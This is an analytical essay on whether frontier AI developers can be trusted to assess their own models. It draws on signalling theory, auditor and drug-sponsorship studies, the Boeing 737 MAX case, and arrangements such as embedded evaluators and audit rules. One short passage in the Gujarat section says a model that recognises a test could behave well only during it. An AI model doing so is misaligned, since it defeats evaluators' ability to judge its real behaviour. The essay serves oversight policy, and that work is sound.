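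*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an informed sender whose claims the receiver can't check, and finds that the sender reports only a broad range that contains the truth. Suppose, for example, that a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that officials delay a release in proportion to the danger they expect. The developer agrees that more dangerous models need longer delays, but always wants the delay that would suit a model 10 points safer than its own.

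Officials can't rely on exact figures from the developer. If they did, a developer whose model is a 60 would claim 50. Officials would learn to add 10, the developer would respond by claiming 40, and the figures would soon be meaningless. But the developer can still credibly say "low" or "high" if officials take "low" to mean anything up to 70 and "high" to mean anything above it. Officials then respond to the midpoint of each range, treating "low" as a 35 and "high" as an 85. A developer whose model is exactly at 70 wants it to be treated as a 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one word. At any other score, the accurate word gets the developer closer to the treatment it wants.

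"High" is more informative than "low" because it narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "low" leaves a range of 70. If the developer instead wanted its model treated as 10 points more dangerous than it is, perhaps because alarm helped its sales, the dividing line would move to 30 and "low" would be more informative.

The more the developer's aims differ from the officials', the less it can convey. In this example, once the developer wants its model treated as if it were 25 points safer than it is, officials learn nothing even from a report of "low" or "high". Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both settle on the most informative way of communicating. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but its messages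 carry no information if their interests are directly opposed.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes checkable evidence and lying without consequences as the two ends of a continuum. Most of what a developer tells officials falls in between. An outside tester with the same version of the model can reproduce a benchmark score, but can hardly verify a judgement that catastrophic risk "remains low" in the same way. A false statement may also bring legal penalties, such as those in California, or damage the developer's credibility later.

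### A worked example of biased verdicts

Developers and testers often reduce their evidence to a verdict that a model is either safe enough to release or dangerous. The usefulness of either verdict depends on how often the assessor gives it to safe models and how often to dangerous ones.

Suppose 50 of 100 models are dangerous. A neutral assessor clears 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. A developer that wants to release its models clears 98% of the safe ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. A developer that gains from alarm warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones.

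| Assessor | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is safe | Chance that a model with a warning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Developer that wants to release | 49 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 49 of 79 (62%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Developer that gains from alarm | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35 of 40 (88%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |

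Before any briefing, an official would give a model a 50% chance of being safe. Clearance from the developer that wants to release raises this only to 62%, because that developer clears 30 of the 50 dangerous models. Its warnings are more reliable than the neutral assessor's, since it hardly ever warns about a safe model. The developer that gains from alarm warns too often. Its clearances are nearly as reliable as the neutral assessor's, but a quarter of its warnings are false.

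An outsider therefore has to know whether the developer wants a release or gains from alarm. If an official thinks the two are equally likely, a warning means an 80% chance of danger on average, and a clearance means a 71% chance of safety. The official will then trust the warning too little if the developer wanted to release, and too much if it wanted publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have had both incentives at once.

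A company's actions after it warns about a model give some indication of how far to trust the warning. A developer that keeps the model off general sale gives up revenue, so its warning is more like one made against its commercial interest. A warning issued alongside an offer to sell the model deserves less credit, although it may still be true.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that half of all models are dangerous. If only one in ten were, a warning would be correct 69% of the time if it came from the developer that wants to release, 50% from the neutral assessor and 25% from the developer that gains from alarm. The order stays the same because it depends on how much more often each one warns about dangerous models than about safe ones. The developer that wants to release warns about dangerous models 20 times as often, the neutral assessor nine times and the developer that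 gains from alarm three times.

Knowing the developer's stake helps an official interpret its report, but having to disclose that stake could also affect whether the developer makes a report at all. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) modelled a seller who uses information to steer buyers towards more profitable products. If a rule forces the seller to reveal which products those are, steering no longer works, and he may stop sharing information. A company briefing officials on a single model has less room to steer than a shop with many products, so the result weakens the case for officials knowing the stake but doesn't overturn it.

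Nobody has measured how often AI developers clear dangerous models or warn about safe ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. Several of them work for organisations that could supply the audits they recommend, so they have a stake too, and the record is worth examining directly.

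### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year randomised trial of 473 factories, most of them in textiles. About half stayed in the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

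- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

In the existing system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For example, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, while the engineers found that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than taking all the measurements would usually cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

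The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the factories under the new rules. This is the most useful finding for judging AI developers, because it suggests that the bias came mainly from the incentives, not from a few dishonest firms. The old system already had safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same factory and the threat of losing one's licence, but they had not been enough to prevent false reports.

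Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

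The trial is a reason to be careful even with outside testers of AI models if the developer picks them, pays them and can drop them. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer testing its own model is under the same pressure more directly. Repeating a random sample of tests is also easy to apply to AI, as long as the second tester gets the same version of the model.

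Other features of the trial have no equivalent in AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, whereas AI developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds. The regulator could close a factory, and about 10% of the factories studied had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the trial. Without that threat, honest reports might not have changed what factories did. The researchers could choose from dozens of certified audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model.

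Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day. Similarly, a model that recognises a test could behave well just for the test. Unannounced tests may not solve this problem, because the model may still recognise them.

### Industry-sponsored drug and device studies

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether doctors use their products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.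 The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship mattered.

By the usual standards, sponsored studies looked at least as sound as independent ones. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups of studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected results to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of independent studies did.

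Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, and her colleagues listed several possible sources of a bias that standard quality checks can't explain (Medical Xpress, 2017). They include how the sponsor frames the question, designs and runs the study, and analyses the data, as well as selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A company might, for instance, run a trial perfectly but compare its drug with a low dose of a weak rival. Companies may also prefer to fund trials of products that already look promising, which could innocently explain some of the gap. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results.

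A developer can run every test well and still favour its model through the choice of tests, so careful methods don't make a system card neutral. Officials should read the results before the conclusions. A 27% difference is large enough to mislead doctors, but it is far from the wholesale invention of readings in Gujarat, and it doesn't justify dismissing everything a sponsor publishes.

The comparison with AI has limits. Many of the studies in the review involved outside researchers as well as the company, while a developer's own staff run most of the tests in its system card. Doctors can often find independent trials of the same drug, but officials may have no other tests of an unreleased model. These differences suggest the bias could be larger in AI. But a drug company almost always wants its product to look good, so readers know which way to correct. AI developers sometimes gain from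 a frightening result, so a reader who always assumed a model was more dangerous than reported would sometimes be wrong.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The agency has long lacked the staff to check every detail, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them.

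Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

The House transportation committee found in its final report, published in September 2020, that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding. The company also made MCAS more powerful late in development, and many FAA officials did not know. Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding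 Boeing employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure.

Somebody at Boeing had seen the danger years before the crashes, which shows that knowledge inside a company may not reach the people who have to decide. The case also shows that a late change can invalidate an earlier assessment, which matters for AI developers that keep training a model after they brief officials. Many of the employees with delegated authority felt pressure from the company that paid them despite their formal duty to the FAA, and staff who test models for an AI developer have no comparable duty.

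Officials made mistakes too, and better information would not by itself have led them to a better decision about the MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the plane might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The largest difference is that AI developers don't need a certificate, as Boeing did. The FAA could have refused to approve the MAX, or taken back the work it had delegated. Aviation also has detailed engineering rules and decades of accident data, so investigators could trace the crashes to a specific flaw. It might be much harder to prove that a model contributed to a cyberattack.

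One disaster can't show how often delegation fails. The FAA delegated work for decades while flying became very safe, and people study the MAX because something went wrong. In December 2020, Congress tightened the system and gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work, but kept delegation. Lawmakers evidently thought the agency still needed the companies' engineers.

### The case for self-assessment

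An AI developer can similarly argue that nobody else could do the work as well. It knows its model best because it has the training records, every earlier version and months of reports from staff who use the model daily. OpenAI needed close knowledge of both the test and the model to discover that a label in its test software was revealing answers.

A developer knows its own model well, but it can still miss problems. CAISI, for example, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. People who built a system may also share assumptions about how others will use it, as Boeing's did when they expected pilots to respond to MCAS within seconds. Knowledge also makes a conflict of interest more harmful, because a company that knows its product's flaws can choose which ones to leave out.

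The developer also has more computing power and more specialists than any outside tester. Many outside groups couldn't easily run a test as long as the one in which Astra attacked a browser, so officials will probably have to depend on the developer for tests this long for some time.

A developer can share money and equipment with outside testers. Anthropic has promised computing power for government testing, and some important tests, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy, are cheap to run once built. Specialists are harder to lend, since an employee who helps an outside tester still works for the developer.

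The strongest argument for having a developer assess its own model is that it can test the model during training, long before any outsider sees it. Its staff may start using the model well before release, so an assessment at release would come too late to prevent any harm the model might already have caused inside the company. Anthropic, for example, reviewed Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model widely.

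That is a good reason for the developer to test first, but not to be the only tester. An early result helps other people only if they hear about it, and Boeing kept its 2012 simulator result to itself for years. Early results can also go out of date, because further training may add abilities or change how the model behaves. Outsiders would need to see the developer's early findings and then check the version it plans to sell.

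Developers also argue that they have too much to lose from a false assessment. A company that clears a dangerous model could lose customers and the trust of officials, and could face lawsuits. Because developers brief the same agencies on one model after another, they have more reason to protect their credibility than Grossman's seller, who never meets his buyer again.

Reputation is a good check on false claims when others soon discover them. If a developer overstates a benchmark score on a public model, rivals can rerun the test within days. Reputation is a weaker check on claims about a rare danger that may not appear for years, or about tests that stay secret. It can even make assessments less reliable, depending on whom the assessor wants to impress. In Gujarat, auditors had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency because the factories they audited hired them. Similarly, an AI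 developer wants investors to believe that it releases models on time.

Boeing had an excellent reputation and faced enormous liability if its planes failed, but neither prevented the 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The executives who approve a release may also have left by the time the company pays.

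Liability also has an upper limit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $50 billion has the same amount at risk whether its model causes $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it gives too little weight to a small chance of the larger disaster. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives developers a good reason to prevent ordinary failures, but a weaker one to prevent the catastrophes that officials most want to hear about.

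## Putting the assessment in other hands

Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that the company's own reports on its models are not enough. In a September essay on slowing AI development, he wrote that the reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as Ball noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026). He proposed bringing in outsiders, but those who need the developer's money or permission may be slow to report what it would rather leave out.

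Five questions help to show how much an assessor depends on the developer:

- Who chooses it? A developer that can pick from several assessors may pick the most lenient, and the others will notice.
- Who pays it? In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest under reforms that included paying them from a central fund.
- What may it see? A tester who gets only the finished model can't tell which unfavourable results the developer left out of its report.
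- Who controls publication? If the developer can edit or block a report, readers can't tell a clean result from a suppressed one.
- Who can dismiss it? A developer can dismiss an assessor quietly by not offering it the next model, as Anthropic did to UK AISI with Mythos 5.1.

The answers affect one another. A right to publish is less useful to an assessor that expects to lose its access for using it. The questions also don't measure skill, and a completely independent assessor could still miss a dangerous ability.

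### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation that works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such an evaluator ongoing access. The evaluator would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

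Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and one source said its talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

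Anthropic published its terms a week later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The highest level adds employee-like access.

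Only METR had the highest level of access in October. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

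SecureBio started at the lowest level, by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is to test models and their safeguards, but its partnership was also at an early stage. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

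A summary can easily omit these differences. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that METR, SecureBio and Accenture were all embedded with "employee-like access". Under the October terms, this was true only of METR. Anthropic may have given the others more access since, but an official who hears that three organisations are embedded should ask which of them can publish without permission.

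METR had seen confidential material before this arrangement. For a review of Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they have to take on trust.

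The strongest objection to the new arrangement is that Anthropic can end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's terms, published a month later, address part of his complaint by letting METR publish, but they don't give METR a right to stay. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) also points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

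Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A regulator sends the examiners, and the bank can't dismiss them. METR has some protection because its role is public, so dismissing it would embarrass Anthropic. Keeping it away from one sensitive project would attract less attention. The day before Anthropic published its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any limits on access. Agreeing to disclose those limits would make it harder for Anthropic to exclude METR quietly.

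Money is less of a problem for METR. Its *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluation work, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR needs both to do this work, so it still depends on the companies it evaluates.

METR has published at least one finding that was awkward for Anthropic. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. So the finding is good evidence that METR can embarrass Anthropic politically, but weaker evidence that it could publish something that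 hurt sales.

OpenAI's position is less specific. It told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But it also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said the edits left their main conclusions intact, but an official who reads only the summary will still be influenced by tone and emphasis.

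### The auditor in the White House accord

The six companies that signed September's White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) are each due to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it. RBC-Ukraine notes that the accord calls for independent reviews but gives no clear instructions for conducting them. The administration also hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

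Signatories could satisfy such a short text in different ways. One might give a specialist firm months of access to its training records and publish the findings, while another might hire an accounting firm to confirm that a safety committee meets every quarter. Both could truthfully tell officials that they had an external auditor. An audit of this kind tends to examine a company's procedures rather than a particular model, so officials wouldn't learn from it whether the next model can hack into a bank.

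### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal more directly with outside assessors. As introduced in February 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, who would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

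Licences and registers can keep out unqualified assessors, but if developers can choose among the licensed ones, those assessors still have to compete for their business. Similarly, a legal duty to have an audit stops a developer from skipping audits, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one unless the law also restricts who hires and dismisses auditors.

Amodei now wants Congress to require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. According to Johnson, he suggested that CAISI could decide when a developer must pause. This would partly remove the developer's choice of assessor, but it would give a lot of power to a centre with a very small budget and little freedom to publish.

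The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed terms. It appeared on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with legal duties in the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

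Developers who sign the code also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission. They send any available outside reports to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. However, the developer still chooses the evaluators and decides whether its search was good enough before any regulator reviews the decision.

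The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What it may see | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | US government | US taxpayers | Models the developer supplies, often with fewer safeguards | The administration, which halted publication in June | Developer or government |
| UK AISI testing | UK government | UK taxpayers | Models the developer supplies | Mainly UK AISI | Developer, for each new model |
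| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no payment but receives access and tokens | Most internal systems | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (October terms) | Anthropic | Not public | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic |
| Faculty at Anthropic (October terms) | Anthropic | Both firms plan to invest; fees not public | Less than METR | Fewer rights than METR | Anthropic |
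| OpenAI's outside evaluators | OpenAI | Not public | Agreed before testing | Evaluator, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| White House accord auditor | Developer | Presumably the developer | No clear rule | No clear rule | Developer |
| EU code evaluators | Developer | No fixed rule | Enough to carry out the tests | Evaluator, within confidentiality limits | Developer, which must then find another or justify having none |

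The developer can end every arrangement in the table. The two government institutes don't depend on the developer for money, but they see only what it supplies. METR sees much more but is there at Anthropic's invitation. An official who can get both a government test and an embedded evaluator's report should ask for both, because the two are likely to miss different things.

### Rules against conflicts of interest

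*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions outsiders can rely on. Its rules on conflicts of interest come mostly from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues say a company's internal audit team is never independent enough, even if it doesn't report to the people who build the product.

They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Other people on the audit could own shares but would have to disclose them. Shares held through investment funds are harder to deal with. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and the index company MSCI added them to its global indexes on 30 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Many people with an ordinary pension may now own a tiny part of Anthropic without having chosen to, and disqualifying all of them would leave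 few auditors. The listing should also make it easier for former employees to sell their shares before they take on audit work.

The paper also says audit firms should avoid "material revenue dependence" on one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for this to work easily. If an audit firm worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord and charged each the same, every client would provide about 17% of its fees, which is over even the 15% limit. The firm would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and more than ten to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or audit firms that also do other kinds of work.

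That other work can create its own conflict of interest. The paper calls for strict boundaries between auditing and services such as consulting, because an auditor that hopes to win a consulting contract has a reason to please the client. Accenture advises businesses and governments on using AI, so it could benefit if its customers believed Claude was safe, even if Anthropic never hired it as a consultant. A rule that covered only services to the audited company would not address this conflict.

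Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but they don't consider that sufficient. An auditor on a flat fee may still worry about getting the next contract. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. This includes people leaving an auditor, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI next year may go easy on it now. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. A lead auditor might then approve a subcontractor's work without checking it. To discourage this, the paper suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally,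 which improved results in financial auditing.

Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so an official could check them before a briefing instead of relying on what the developer or evaluator chose to mention. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for an auditor with convenient terms. The paper proposes an oversight body, like the one for US company auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

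AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, already covers some of this. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also says that pay must not depend on results and that evaluators should be free to choose their methods and measures. Disclosure is cheap and quick to introduce, but it doesn't make an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer any more independent. It does let readers treat that evaluator's praise with more caution.

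Brundage and colleagues also say that when a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume that the missing evidence is unfavourable. This applies the sceptical approach in Milgrom's model, and it works better here because an auditor who asked for a specific document knows that the developer refused to provide it.

### The shortage of independent experts

These rules need people to carry them out, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or might like a job at one. Some contributors to two of the main studies on outside assessment have already moved to developers. Dean Ball, who worked on both the Carnegie Endowment report and the auditing paper, has joined OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the Carnegie report, has joined Anthropic. Another Carnegie contributor went to the California office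 that receives developers' incident reports, so governments also gain from some of this movement.

Developers' fear of leaks could worsen the shortage of evaluators. Developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also require a separate team for each developer and make each team more dependent on its host. METR instead keeps its embedded team's work secret from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. This makes better use of scarce evaluators, but the developer has to trust that the work stays secret within METR.

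A large audit could also combine several organisations. An accounting firm could run it while specialists test the model for biological or hacking risks. Many more people have general audit skills, such as checking records and interviewing staff, than can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. The audit would then need fewer people with ties to developers, and they would have less influence over the conclusion.

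The Federation of American Scientists has proposed using federally funded research centres, which could add assessors who don't depend on developers' money. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Another assessor would make the process slower and more expensive, and the centres would need specialists in frontier models, who are scarce everywhere.

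### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a safety decision that outsiders could only partly check. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

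The quoted passage is about a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train, though Johnson reported this as a six-week delay to a model's release. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it had better systems for catching misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another.

| Claim | What an outsider could check | What outsiders had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
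| Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January | Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month | The original start date and when training actually begins |
| The reason was safety and security | The prospectus also cited protection against theft of the weights | Whether a shortage of chips or an engineering problem played a part |
| No incident prompted the delay | No public report contradicts it | Whether one happened in private |
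| It is moving well over 100 staff to safety and security | Very little | How many moved and what they do now |
| It fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Nothing | How many were serious |
| It paused the general release of some models | Which models are on sale | Whether the others were otherwise ready |

The prospectus is the best outside evidence of the delay. Tech Trenches, a critical blog that drew attention to it, thinks Anthropic probably moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for the November essay. But the company wrote both documents, so neither is independent confirmation, and a lawsuit could take years to reveal a false date.

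It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't establish what investors thought of the delay.

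Amodei said the delay would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company therefore set the standard, will decide whether it has met it, and controls the records that could show whether it did. In September, after an earlier pause, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals, like the public, cannot verify whether a developer has met its standard, and OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

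METR's embedded team is in the best position to check. It could look for the original training schedule, ask staff privately why it changed, and see when the computers start work in January. But Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, so redactions could cover some of the evidence. METR could at least confirm publicly that the dates were accurate without revealing anything else about the training run.

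A developer could also make its next delay easier to verify. When it first sets a training date, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with unpatched software flaws, and release the plan after training starts. The hash would prove that the developer had not changed the text, though not that it had meant to keep to the original date. The developer could also publish in advance the conditions for ending the delay and let an outside evaluator decide whether it had met them.

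### Briefing officials before better arrangements exist

A developer with a model to release next month can't wait for Congress to license auditors or for the profession to train more of them. But it can give up some of its control over the assessment now:

1. Let someone else choose the assessor. The developer could list every organisation that has the skills and is willing, and ask officials to pick one. If they decline, it could choose at random.
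2. Fix the payment before testing starts, preferably through a foundation or another body that doesn't gain from the release. The assessor should receive the same amount whatever it finds.
3. Give the assessor the version meant for release, one without safeguards, and a list of all internal tests. Anything the developer refuses to share should appear in the assessor's report, with the reason.
4. Agree on publication terms before granting access. The contract should define narrow categories for redaction, set a deadline for the developer's comments, and let the assessor object to redactions publicly.
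5. Promise access to the next few models as well, so that an unfavourable report doesn't cost the assessor its next job. If the developer ends the arrangement early, it should tell officials why.
6. Put conflicts of interest on the first page of the briefing. They should include fees, free computing power, shares, recent jobs and close personal ties, for the developer's own testers as well as the outsiders.
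7. Let the assessor speak to officials without the developer in the room, and don't ask what it told them.

Each step has a drawback. An assessor chosen by officials may know the model less well, and a fixed deadline for comments could leave a mistake in the published text. A promise of future access makes it harder to remove an assessor who does poor work, so the contract should allow dismissal for incompetence or leaks and let someone outside the company settle disputes.

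A small developer, or one with only a week left, may find nobody qualified to test its model. It should then tell officials whom it asked and when, and treat the missing assessment as a reason for a smaller first release. If it has a willing assessor but little time, it should start with the private conversation between the assessor and officials, which takes an hour and requires no new tests.
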